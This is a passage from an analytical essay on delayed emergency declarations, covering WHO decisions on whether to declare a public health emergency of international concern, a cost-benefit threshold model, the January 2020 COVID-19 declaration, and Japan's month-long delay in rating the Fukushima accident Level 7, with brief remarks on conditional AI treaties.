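Committees also changed how they interpreted the requirement for a coordinated response. For H1N1, polio and West African Ebola, an outbreak met the requirement if it called for coordination. In the smaller Ebola outbreak before Kivu, the committee wanted the whole international community to support the response but saw no need for a declaration, because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive". Under the second interpretation, a country that responds well makes a declaration less likely, which is defensible but is not part of the definition.

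*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat et al., 2025) extended the analysis to 101 statements, from April 2009 to November 2023. One researcher read and coded each statement without a preset list of categories, and the research team then agreed on the main themes. The study confirmed the earlier finding of inconsistency but also found improvement. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 words afterwards, and began to include declarations of conflicts of interest and accounts of disagreement among committee members. The mpox committee of 2022 was the first to work through all three criteria openly, but it did not go through them again when it advised ending the emergency in 2023. It cited the fall in cases and a preference for long-term management.

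Both teams could study only what the committees published, which may omit much of the discussion or rationalise a decision that members reached on other grounds. Coding these statements also takes judgement, and the teams differ on the 217-word statement from the first H1N1 committee. Mullen and colleagues record the committee as finding all three criteria met, including that the event was extraordinary, while Hemmat and colleagues say that it declared the emergency without explicitly calling the event extraordinary. Counts of which criteria a committee "used" therefore deserve some caution, although the contradictions between outbreaks are too numerous to be an artefact of coding.

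Mullen and colleagues recommend that every statement address each criterion in turn, with the evidence for and against, and that committees include legal experts. Hemmat and colleagues want a standard interpretation of the criteria. Either reform would make decisions easier to compare but would leave open how large a risk justifies declaring an emergency.

### The decision as a threshold

A simple model can make that question more precise. Let *p* be the probability that the disease will spread seriously between countries. Let *L* be the loss that a declaration would avoid if it did, which is only part of the total damage because a declaration cannot prevent all of it. Let *C* be the cost of declaring, such as lost trade and tourism, which countries pay whether or not the disease spreads. Declaring is worthwhile when

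*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

In the earlier example of the port city with eleven unexplained cases of pneumonia, suppose that a declaration would cost $1 billion and would avoid $10 billion of losses if the disease spread seriously. The threshold probability of serious spread is then 10%. If the experts put the probability at 15%, the expected saving is $1.5 billion, which exceeds the cost, so the Director-General should declare an emergency.

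In 85 out of 100 such cases, however, the disease would not spread seriously and the declaration would look like a mistake. The WHO can therefore decide well and still raise frequent false alarms, whenever the losses at stake are much larger than the harm the alarm itself does. A single mild outcome, like that of H1N1, is very weak evidence that the WHO's threshold was too low.

Suppose the Director-General also expects blame for a false alarm and dislikes it as much as a $2 billion loss. With an 85% chance of a false alarm, the expected blame is $1.7 billion. This raises the total cost of declaring to $2.7 billion, against the same expected saving of $1.5 billion. The Director-General therefore stays silent, and the world is $0.5 billion worse off on average. With blame *B*, the threshold probability for declaring becomes (*C* + *B*) / (*L* + *B*), which is 3/12, or 25%, in this example.

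Blame for missing a real emergency lowers the threshold. To bring it back down to 10%, the Director-General would have to dread the blame for a miss as much as a loss of $18 billion, nine times as much as the blame for a false alarm. There is no reason to expect governments and newspapers to assign blame in that ratio. However, false alarms do some real damage. If governments start to ignore declarations after several false alarms, the next declaration will achieve less, and that loss should be counted in *C*.

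The affected country weighs a declaration differently because it bears most of the cost and gets only part of the benefit. If $0.8 billion of the cost falls on the port city's country, and only $2 billion of the avoided losses would have been its own, its government should want a declaration only above a probability of 40%. This is a good reason to let the government present its views but not make the decision.

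The model also helps explain some of the disputes. In April 2019 the Kivu committee in effect argued that a declaration would prevent less harm than it caused. This argument makes sense under the model, but the legal definition doesn't provide for it. Article 12 mentions interference with international traffic but doesn't specify whether it counts for or against a declaration. In the Annex 2 flowchart, the prospect of trade restrictions is a reason to notify the WHO, but committees have tended to treat it as a reason not to declare an emergency. A committee that weighs these harms in private but has to justify its decision using the legal definition will probably produce statements like those of June 2019.

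Craig and colleagues compare two outbreaks of May 2026 that differed mainly in *p*. A hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship *MV Hondius* had killed 3 of 11 patients. That 27% fatality rate was close to the 33% among suspected cases in the Ebola outbreak that the WHO declared an emergency that month. But hantavirus rarely passes between people, so a large epidemic was unlikely. They add that political factors matter, including Ebola's fearsome reputation and the disruption it causes to travel and trade.

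All three quantities change while a committee deliberates. If the Director-General in the port city example waits a month for better evidence, the probability of serious spread might rise to 60%. By then the disease would have reached several countries, and a declaration might avoid only $1.5 billion of losses. The expected saving would be $0.9 billion, which is less than the cost, so a declaration that was worth making a month earlier would no longer be worth making.

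### Declaring as a sign of failure

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which first reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, extended the argument about lateness in an October 2026 report on mpox. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the panel's co-chair Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, who said when presenting the report that by the time anyone declares an emergency, "we're already acting too late for so many people."

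The panel cites the history of mpox as evidence. The virus had caused sporadic outbreaks in poor African communities for more than 50 years without attracting much research or money. In that time it developed variants that spread more easily between people, and it eventually reached 82 countries. Els Torreele, who wrote the report, said that there were many warnings in 2023 but that nobody really listened until August 2024. Clark and Torreele want governments to pay for primary health care, local detection and research on neglected diseases before an emergency, rather than scrambling once one has begun.

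This is a strong case for spending earlier, but it gives a Director-General facing an outbreak no reason to withhold a declaration, which can affect only future losses. Torreele accepted this, saying that it remains important to call out an outbreak that is out of control, even though acting so late is wasteful and expensive.

Craig and colleagues see a declaration as valuable because it speeds up funding, coordination between countries and the use of new treatments and tests under emergency rules. It also lets the WHO share information that it would otherwise have to withhold from other states. A year after the second mpox declaration, Michigan Public (2025) reported that countries, foundations and international organisations had pledged $1.1 billion, although critics said the response was still dangerously inadequate.

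## January 2020 and the delayed COVID-19 declaration

Tedros declared COVID-19 a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, a month after the WHO first heard of the outbreak and eight days after the Emergency Committee first met to discuss it. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and Chatham House, a policy institute in London, cites estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. The eight-day delay probably did less harm than the six weeks after the declaration, when most governments still did very little.

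### The first signals from Wuhan

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, were treating patients with unexplained pneumonia. Many, but not all, had visited the Huanan Seafood Market. In one family, the mother had been there but her husband and son had not, and their chest scans looked similar to hers. *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, concludes that there was no definitive evidence of spread between people in December, but that by the end of the month there were signs it was likely.

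On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases. The notices leaked online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. The next day the news reached the WHO by three routes. Taiwan's disease control agency had seen press reports and emailed to ask for more information. A machine translation of one report appeared on ProMED, a public site for outbreak alerts, where the WHO's monitoring system picked it up. The WHO's office in China found a bulletin on the health commission's website that described 27 cases.

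None of these was a notification from the Chinese government, although a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would seem to warrant at least two "yes" answers to the questions in Annex 2.

The WHO's regional office asked China for information on 1 January, and the WHO's representative in Beijing repeated the request on 2 January. On 3 January the regional office invoked the formal verification procedure, and Chinese officials supplied details of 44 cases the same day. On this timeline, China met the 24-hour deadline. But the Congressional Research Service dates the instruction to seek verification to 31 December. If the WHO's office in China passed it on at once, the reply was late. Also on 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for spreading "false rumours" after he discussed the cases with colleagues online.

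The WHO alerted all governments on 5 January and published its first report on the outbreak. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus on 2 January, and a Shanghai laboratory submitted a complete sequence to an open database on 5 January. Foreign laboratories needed the sequence to design a specific test, but it did not become public until 11 January. On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a woman who had arrived from Wuhan five days earlier.

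The most important question, whether the virus spread between people, took longer to answer. On 14 January the WHO told journalists that limited spread between people was "certainly possible", but it also tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of it. The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* records that on the same day China's national health officials warned in a closed conference call of a major public health event. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on national television that people were infecting one another and that health workers were among the sick. The WHO's first mission reached Wuhan that day.

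### Why the committee split

The fifteen-member Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 22 January. It could not agree, and its provisional advice was against a declaration. Wuhan announced new containment measures the same day, so Tedros asked the members to continue on 23 January, when the city went into lockdown. They still disagreed. The WHO mentioned only "divergent views" in its statement after the meeting, but reported in a timeline published in June 2020 that the members were equally divided, so at least one of the fifteen must have been absent or undecided. The committee therefore did not advise a declaration, and offered to meet again within about ten days.

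Much of the available evidence pointed towards an emergency. China reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. A quarter of the confirmed cases were severe, the virus had spread within a health care facility, and chains of infection in Wuhan were already four links long. By a preliminary estimate, each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others on average, and an outbreak grows when that number is above 1. Travellers had carried the virus to at least four countries.

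Nobody had yet confirmed that the virus was passing from person to person outside China, and the committee didn't know its source or how easily it spread. Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency "given its restrictive and binary nature". Because the only options were yes and no, a member who was seriously worried but not yet sure couldn't express that. The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

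China's representatives told the committee about the closure of public transport in Wuhan and nearby cities, and the members welcomed China's efforts. The statement does not record whether the representatives argued against a declaration. Their account could still have weighed against one, because earlier committees had sometimes treated a strong national response as a reason not to declare.

"Too early" is not one of the legal criteria, and infected travellers had already been found in several other countries. The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria by the first meeting on 22 January. Its report leads up to this conclusion with the four questions in Annex 2, which govern notification, not declaration. But the conclusion also holds under the definition in Article 1, unless "extraordinary" means more than a new, sometimes fatal respiratory virus that is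 crossing borders.

The best defence of the members who wanted to wait, that another week would bring better information, holds only if little harm can happen in a week. The official figures greatly understated the outbreak. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* includes an estimate of 12,400 infections in Wuhan by 22 January, with an uncertainty range of about 3,100 to 58,500. The members could not have known this figure, but they knew that hospitals were looking for a new disease with a new test and would miss many cases.

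Tedros could have declared an emergency anyway, as he did for mpox in 2022 with less support than an evenly divided committee would have given him. Instead he accepted the committee's advice. In Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020), a report from the day of the decision, he called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one.

### The declaration and the word "pandemic"

Tedros flew to Beijing and met President Xi Jinping on 28 January. On his return he reconvened the committee, citing the continued rise in cases and evidence of spread between people outside China. On 30 January the members agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and he declared the emergency the same day.

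| Date | The WHO's decision | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Alerts all governments | 44 in China |
| 23 January | Does not declare an emergency | 557 in China, with 17 deaths; others in Thailand, Japan, South Korea and the United States, and a possible case in Singapore |
| 30 January | Declares an emergency | 7,711 in China, with 170 deaths; 98 in 18 other countries, with no deaths |
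| 11 March | Calls the outbreak a pandemic | 118,000 in 114 countries |

The figure of 98 comes from the WHO's later timeline. The committee heard of 83 cases in the 18 countries, according to the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). Only seven of those patients had not travelled in China.

The main change during the week was that there was more evidence. The virus had reached more countries, and three of them had confirmed that it was spreading between people. This evidence made the decision easier, but it largely showed the spread that a declaration on 23 January would have warned about.

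The term "pandemic" had no legal force because the regulations then in force did not use or define it. The WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, after growing public demand. The Independent Panel attributes that demand to a failure to understand that the WHO had already issued its highest alert in January.

### The charge of deference to China

President Donald Trump accused the WHO of complacency towards Beijing and of failing to provide the information needed to stem the pandemic. The WHO denied both charges. Medical Xpress' *WHO says first alerted to virus by its office, not China* (2020) reports that the WHO published its first timeline in April 2020 partly to answer such criticism. That version mentioned only the Wuhan health commission in its account of how the outbreak was discovered, so a reader could easily conclude that China had reported the cases. The June version makes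 clear that the WHO's own staff had found the commission's bulletin online.

Some of the WHO's conduct fits the accusation. On 14 January it tweeted a reassuring Chinese finding while Chinese officials were privately much more worried. In its statement of 30 January, the committee praised China's "commitment to transparency", although police had punished a doctor four weeks earlier for talking about the outbreak. The committee also asked that people see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China".

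But the WHO had warned every government within a week of learning about the outbreak, and on the day of the tweet it mentioned that the virus might spread between people. It also needed China's agreement to visit Wuhan, which it got only on 15 January. Xi and Tedros agreed on a larger international mission on 28 January, and Beijing gave the advance team its final approval twelve days later. An organisation that depends on a government for access and data has reason to be polite to it, whatever its leaders privately think, so it is hard to tell from public statements whether the WHO was deferring to China or protecting its access.

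The Independent Panel criticised both China and the WHO. Its interim report, quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*, found that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures "more forcefully" after the first cases. The main report describes the WHO's early alerts as fast but criticises its advice on risk. The WHO based this advice on the balance of existing evidence, as it usually did. The panel thinks the WHO could instead have told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until evidence showed otherwise.

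On 14 January 2020 there was "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people and no clear evidence that it didn't, so the advice depended on which was assumed by default. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also leaves open where the burden of proof lies when evidence is unclear.

### What eight days cost

In its early stages an unchecked epidemic grows exponentially, which means that the number of infections doubles at regular intervals. The effect of a delay is then

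growth factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

Three studies in the systematic review estimated that infections doubled every 6.4 to 7.4 days. At the 6.4-day rate, infections would have doubled 1.25 times (8 ÷ 6.4) in the eight days from 22 to 30 January, an increase by a factor of about 2.4 (2^1.25). A city with 100 infections on 22 January would have had about 240 on 30 January.

Other researchers found much faster growth. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, used individual case reports and domestic travel data to reconstruct the early epidemic in Wuhan. They estimated that infections doubled every 2.3 to 3.3 days and that each patient infected 5.7 others, more than twice the upper figure given to the committee. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*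 reviewed 11 studies whose average doubling times ranged from 2.3 to 7.4 days.

| Doubling time | Growth factor over eight days | 100 infections become |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 days | 2.1 | 210 |
| 6.4 days | 2.4 | 240 |
| 3.3 days | 5.4 | 540 |
| 2.3 days | 11.1 | 1,110 |

Reported cases are a poor guide to which row is right. China's confirmed cases rose almost fourteenfold between 23 and 30 January, which would mean a doubling every 1.8 days, faster than any of the 11 averages. Part of that rise must have come from hospitals catching up on testing. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* estimates that Wuhan had detected only about 5% of its infections between 1 and 22 January. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* points out that a change in doubling time shows a change in transmission only if the reporting rate stays the same.

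The formula gives the effect of acting eight days late, which is the same as the effect of declaring eight days late only if governments would have acted as soon as they heard the declaration, and few did. The formula also stops working once people change their behaviour. For example, it would overstate growth in Wuhan after 23 January, because the lockdown was slowing the spread of the virus.

### Earlier action in China

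Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton used a fuller model to estimate what earlier measures in China would have achieved. They released the study in March 2020, and *Nature* published it later that year. Their model divides the population into people who can still catch the virus, those infected but not yet infectious, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered, died or gone into isolation. They used mobile phone data to measure movement within and between 340 Chinese cities, and the time from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis to measure how quickly doctors were finding cases.

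The researchers then ran the epidemic again with the measures removed or moved to other dates. The University of Southampton's *Early and combined interventions crucial in tackling Covid-19 spread in China* (2020) gives the main results for cases by the end of February:

| Shift in timing | Measures taken earlier | Measures taken later |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 66% fewer cases | 3 times as many |
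| Two weeks | 86% fewer cases | 7 times as many |
| Three weeks | 95% fewer cases | 18 times as many |

These results fit the simple formula well. Three times as many cases after a week, seven times after two and eighteen times after three all correspond to a doubling time of between four and a half and five days, in the middle of the published range. With a doubling time of five days, cases would triple during the eight-day delay in declaring.

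In the model, finding and isolating infected people reduced the total number of cases the most, and social distancing had an effect of similar size. The ban on travel between cities had the smallest effect, because the virus had left Hubei before the ban began. With no measures, the model produced 67 times as many cases.

Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* notes that the model assumes patients infect nobody once detected, which probably exaggerates the benefit of detection. The model also implies that China found more than half of all infections, far more than the 5% estimated for Wuhan in early January. Many measures began at almost the same time, so the researchers had to group them, and the effect of any single measure, such as closing schools, is unknown. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint on the impact of non-pharmaceutical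 interventions*, Rowland Kao, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, warned that phone data underrepresent older people, who were more likely to fall severely ill. His colleague Mark Woolhouse added that acting earlier is better "if and only if" the sole aim is to keep the first wave small, because the model leaves out social and economic costs.

Locking down Wuhan one week earlier is a more realistic scenario than doing so three weeks earlier. On 2 January, three weeks before the lockdown, the WHO was still waiting for its first answer from Beijing, and nobody could have justified closing a city of millions. By 16 January, Thailand and Japan had both reported cases, and China's health officials had already given their private warning.

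An earlier declaration could not have brought these gains. China, which had almost all known cases, locked down Wuhan a week before the WHO declared an emergency. It could have acted a week earlier only if local officials had reported and published what they knew sooner. The declaration was mainly useful to countries that the virus had barely reached.

### February 2020

Those countries had a clear warning. On 30 January the committee said it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if governments found cases early, isolated and treated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. On 4 February Tedros told the WHO's Executive Board there was a "window of opportunity", with 99% of cases in China and only 176 elsewhere.

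The Independent Panel calls February "a lost month". Only a minority of countries set up comprehensive measures, a handful of them before they had a confirmed case. A large number did not act seriously until March, when they had widespread cases, saw the virus spreading elsewhere, or had hospitals filling with patients. Many governments acted around the time the WHO began to speak of a pandemic, but patients were arriving at the same time and may well have influenced those governments more than the WHO's use of the word.

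The panel says governments failed to act because they did not grasp the threat or know how to respond to it, and because "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than concerted action while the consequences were uncertain. Exponential growth makes this mistake easy. A country with ten undetected infections on 30 January and a doubling time of 6.4 days would have had fewer than fifty two weeks later, which few health ministries would notice. By 11 March it would have had about 850. Infections would have grown about 85-fold over those 41 days, compared with 2.4-fold over the eight days before the declaration.

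The comparison is rough, since some countries did slow the virus during February, but it is still strong evidence that late responses did more damage than the late declaration. Countries also fared very differently after the same declaration. The panel studied 28 national responses in depth, and New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam were among the countries that aimed for aggressive containment. Several governments in the region had rebuilt their emergency systems after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Formal ratings of preparedness did not predict success. The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index.

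Some governments that wanted to act lacked the means. In early February Tedros warned that deliveries of face masks and protective suits were four to six months late, and no international stockpile was large enough to cover the shortage.

Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, drew the same distinction when it presented its findings. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the panel thought the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, but that countries did so little after the actual declaration that the world might have ended up in much the same position. This seems right for the governments that waited until March, since they ignored the warning when it came and getting it eight days earlier would not have helped them, but the few that were ready to act could have started sooner.

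## Fukushima and the late rating of a nuclear accident

Japan took 32 days to give the accident at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant the top rating on the international severity scale, although most of the radioactive release occurred in the first few days. The delay probably put few people at greater risk, because evacuation orders did not depend on the rating. But when the top rating came, the accident seemed to have suddenly got worse, even though it was slowly coming under control.

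### How the scale works

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates the severity of nuclear events for the public, much as magnitude scales do for earthquakes. The IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) classifies Levels 1 to 3 as incidents and Levels 4 to 7 as accidents. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

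| Level | Official name | Release to the air, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or the equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | More than about 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Mayak waste tank explosion, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | One death from radiation |
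| 3 | Serious incident | No criterion | Severe radiation burns to a worker's hand |
| 2 | Incident | No criterion | A dose above 10 millisieverts to a member of the public, about four years of natural radiation |
| 1 | Anomaly | No criterion | A dose above the annual legal limit to a member of the public |

Officials rate an event on three criteria and use the highest result: harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material inside a plant, and loss of "defence in depth", the layers of backup equipment and procedures that prevent accidents. Loss of these layers alone can justify at most Level 3, and damaged barriers at most Level 5. Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 because its reactor core was damaged, although very little radiation escaped. To rate a reactor accident at Level 6 or 7, officials must estimate how much radioactive material has escaped,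 which is very difficult while the reactor is out of control.

The country where the event occurs assigns the rating. Participation is voluntary, and the rating creates no legal duty for any country. The duty to notify under the Early Notification Convention does not depend on the rating. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, its public guide to the scale, warns governments not to use ratings to trigger emergency action. A reactor that has lost all cooling but not yet leaked might rate only Level 3, even though people nearby need to leave at that point.

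### From the earthquake to Level 7

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. It cut the plant's outside power, and the reactors that were running shut down automatically. The tsunami flooded the site at 15:36. Six minutes later the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), first notified officials that the plant had lost power. An hour later it reported trouble getting cooling water into the reactors. By that evening Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had told the IAEA that the plant was on heightened alert and that nobody had detected a release.

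| Date | Events at the plant | Japan's highest rating | Orders to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Tsunami disables power and cooling | None | Leave within 3 km; stay indoors from 3 to 10 km |
| 12 March | Hydrogen explosion at unit 1 | 4 | Leave within 10 km, later 20 km |
| 14–15 March | Explosions at units 3 and 4; very large releases | 4 | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km |
| 18 March | Emergency cooling continues | 5 | No change |
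| 11 April | Radiation around the plant is falling | 5 | Government announces evacuations beyond 20 km |
| 12 April | No significant change | 7 | No change |

Until 12 April, Japan rated the events separately. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) counts eight ratings for Fukushima Daiichi and the neighbouring Daini plant, including Level 5 for losses of cooling. The Level 7 rating covered the accident as a whole.

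By 14 March, TEPCO's radiation readings implied damage to about 55% of the fuel in unit 1 and at least a quarter of the fuel in unit 3. The company's own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5%, but TEPCO did not publicly acknowledge one until May. A Level 5 rating requires more than a few percent of the core's radioactive content to have escaped from the fuel. The share of fuel damaged is not the same as the share of its content that has escaped, but damage on that scale already made Level 4 look too low.

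The head of the French nuclear safety authority put the accident at Level 5 or 6 on 14 March, higher than Japan's rating at the time, and at Level 6 the next day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not publish a rating, but on 16 March it advised Americans within 50 miles (80 km) of the plant to leave, four times the Japanese evacuation radius. Its chairman also told Congress that a pool of spent fuel at unit 4 had lost all its water, which turned out to be wrong. The French estimate was closer to the eventual rating than the Japanese one, but the American mistake shows how little anyone could verify from abroad.

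### Calculating Level 7

Different radioactive substances do different amounts of harm, so the scale converts each into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. The multiplier for caesium-137 is 40. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in eight days, while caesium-137 takes 30 years and goes on irradiating people from the ground. For these two substances,

iodine-131 equivalent = iodine-131 + 40 × caesium-137.

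NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government panel, each estimated the Fukushima release. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a notice from the economy ministry, sets out both estimates beside the figures for Chernobyl. In terabecquerels, they are:

| Estimate | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Caesium × 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
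| Fukushima, NISA | 130,000 | 6,100 | 244,000 | About 370,000 |
| Fukushima, Safety Commission | 150,000 | 12,000 | 480,000 | 630,000 |
| Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,200,000 |

Caesium makes up less than a tenth of the radioactivity in each row but about two-thirds or more of the total after conversion. NISA based its estimate on an analysis of reactor conditions, while the commission worked backwards from radiation measurements. The totals differ by a factor of 1.7, but the lower one is more than seven times the Level 7 threshold, so the uncertainty did not affect the rating.

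Fukushima had probably already met the criterion for Level 7 when Japan announced Level 5 on 18 March. World Socialist Web Site (2011), a partisan outlet that covered the agencies' joint press conference, reported that most of the radiation had escaped in the first few days after 11 March. Even half of NISA's total would be 185,000 terabecquerels, over three times the Level 7 threshold. According to a press report reposted by Press Panorama (2011), the Safety Commission put the peak release at up to 10,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 an hour. At that rate, the iodine alone would pass the threshold in five hours.

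The two Fukushima estimates are 7% and 12% of the Chernobyl figure, yet both accidents are rated Level 7 because the scale goes no higher. If it continued in tenfold steps, Chernobyl would just reach Level 9, and Fukushima would be at Level 7 or 8, depending on the estimate. A scale with a fixed top cannot distinguish between the worst events, where the differences are largest.

The same arithmetic applies to the ruthenium cloud of 2017. The multiplier for ruthenium-106 is 6, so a release of 250 terabecquerels is equivalent to 1,500 terabecquerels of iodine-131, which is enough for Level 5. But no country admitted to the release, so nobody could give it an official rating.

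### Why the rating took a month

NISA's spokesman said experts had needed time to analyse the data. This explanation is partly convincing, because the power failure had disabled the instruments in the reactors and nobody can directly measure a release from a ruined building. But officials had suggested only days earlier that there was no need to go above Level 5, and the French authority had published a higher rating within four days using less information.

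NISA was also part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the Director General's 2015 report, found that Japan had divided responsibility among several bodies and that lines of authority were not always clear. In the executive summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, an independent commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. That finding concerns the causes of the accident and doesn't show that anyone deliberately kept the rating low.

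### Did the delay put people at risk?

Japan's evacuation orders did not depend on the accident's rating. On 12 March, when the highest rating was Level 4, the government ordered people within 20 km of the plant to leave. It widened the area in which people had to stay indoors on 15 March but did not change the rating until 18 March, when it gave no new orders. According to the IAEA, Japan announced evacuation areas beyond 20 km on 11 April, a day before it raised the rating to Level 7. The United States also advised its citizens to leave without waiting for the rating to reach a particular level.

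Some protective action came late. Wind and rain had left heavy contamination northwest of the plant, including in Iitate, a village about 40 km away. On 30 March the IAEA said that a measurement there exceeded one of its criteria for evacuation, and advised Japan to assess the situation carefully. The IAEA could not order an evacuation, and the government announced only twelve days later that Iitate's residents would have to leave. Kyodo News' *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011) gives estimated doses of nearly 50 millisieverts in the ring between 20 and 30 km, where the government had told people to stay indoors.

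An earlier Level 7 rating might have put pressure on the government to act faster. But officials needed a map of the contamination to decide whom to evacuate, and INES rates the total release, not where the material lands. Slow analysis of measurements explains the late evacuation and the late rating better than one delay having caused the other.

Keeping orders separate from ratings protected people from the delay in the rating. A conditional AI treaty that required a halt only above a certain level of severity would lack this protection, because a month's delay in the rating would delay the halt by a month.

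### Warnings and forecasts

Slow warnings inside Japan endangered people more directly. The Diet's commission found that only about a fifth of residents in the town hosting the plant knew of the accident when the government ordered the first 3 km evacuation, nearly six hours after the tsunami. Many people within 10 km learned of the accident only with the next order, early on 12 March. Japan had separate plans for nuclear emergencies and natural disasters, and neither allowed for both happening at once, according to the emergency response volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

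The official inquiries disagreed about another possible source of warning, SPEEDI, a Japanese computer system for predicting where radioactive material would travel and what doses people would receive. The plant's instruments had failed, so SPEEDI's operators had no figure for the release and assumed an arbitrary one. The results could show the likely direction of the plume but not the actual doses. The government did not publish any results until 23 March. By then, many residents of the town of Namie had fled northwest, the direction in which the worst contamination spread.

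A government-appointed committee concluded that even these limited forecasts could have helped towns choose when and in which direction to evacuate. The Diet's commission doubted that they were reliable enough to set the first evacuation zones. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) quotes technical advice that supports the commission's view. According to that advice, control-room staff cannot predict the timing, size or duration of most severe releases, so dose forecasts are no basis for urgent decisions.

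Both inquiries can be right. The area closest to a failing reactor has to be evacuated before anyone knows which way the wind will carry the release, so officials should base the first evacuation order on the condition of the plant. A forecast that showed only the direction of the release could still have helped families choose a route two days later.

### How the late rating damaged trust

On 12 April the Japanese government had to explain why the accident was now on the same level as Chernobyl when nothing new had happened at the plant. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) warned that many people might misunderstand the news, and noted that radiation around the plant was gradually decreasing. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributed the change to new data on the release.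 People who had heard "Level 5" for more than three weeks could reasonably conclude either that the accident was getting worse or that officials had been playing it down.

The IAEA later advised that raising a low provisional rating or lowering a high one damages trust. This seems likely, but nobody has measured how much the change of 12 April damaged trust. TEPCO's avoidance of the word "meltdown" for two months and the unpublished SPEEDI forecasts may well have damaged it more.

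The Level 7 rating was also provisional. The economy ministry left the official rating to a panel of specialists, who would decide it once investigators had established the causes. *International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)*, published years later by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, still describes the accident as "provisionally evaluated" at Level 7.

### What the IAEA changed

In March 2011 the IAEA's role was mainly to exchange official information and coordinate assistance, and did not include publishing its own forecast of how the accident might develop. Slides from the IAEA (2021) describe a system that ran through contact points designated by governments. The IAEA had trouble communicating with the Japanese contact point until its Director General, Yukiya Amano, visited Tokyo and the agency stationed liaison officers there.

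Member states unanimously adopted a non-binding Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that September. The Option Space, in a post on whether AI accidents would lead to international agreements, contrasts it with the binding conventions of 1986. One reason for the difference may be that by 2011 states already had a duty to warn one another.

The plan did give the IAEA a larger role in emergencies. Its staff now analyse an accident's potential consequences and present scenarios of how it could develop, a task known as assessment and prognosis. This gives other governments a second opinion from a body with no interest in protecting a power company. However, the analysis still depends heavily on data from the country that had the accident, and that country does not have to act on it.

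The plan also called for a review of how governments use INES, which led to the IAEA's 2014 guidance. Under the 2009 manual, officials were expected to base a provisional rating on what had happened so far. Under the new guidance, they should give their best judgement of the final outcome or, where that is too uncertain, a range or a minimum. The guidance says the only defensible answer in the first days at Fukushima was "between Levels 3 and 7", and that officials could have said "at least Level 5" once it was clear that fuel had melted. It also says officials should add up the releases from all reactors on a site and rate the total as one event.

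A minimum rating, such as "at least 5", would have been more honest than the ratings Japan gave, and a later move to 7 would not have looked like a reversal. But a range can be too wide to be useful. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it, so a range from Level 3 to Level 7 spans a factor of about 10,000. The guidance therefore tells officials to concentrate at that stage on the state of the plant and on what people should do.

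More than 70 participants from 51 countries reviewed a new draft of the manual in April 2018, according to the IAEA (2018). The draft drew on the experience of Fukushima and had an extra chapter on communicating with the public.

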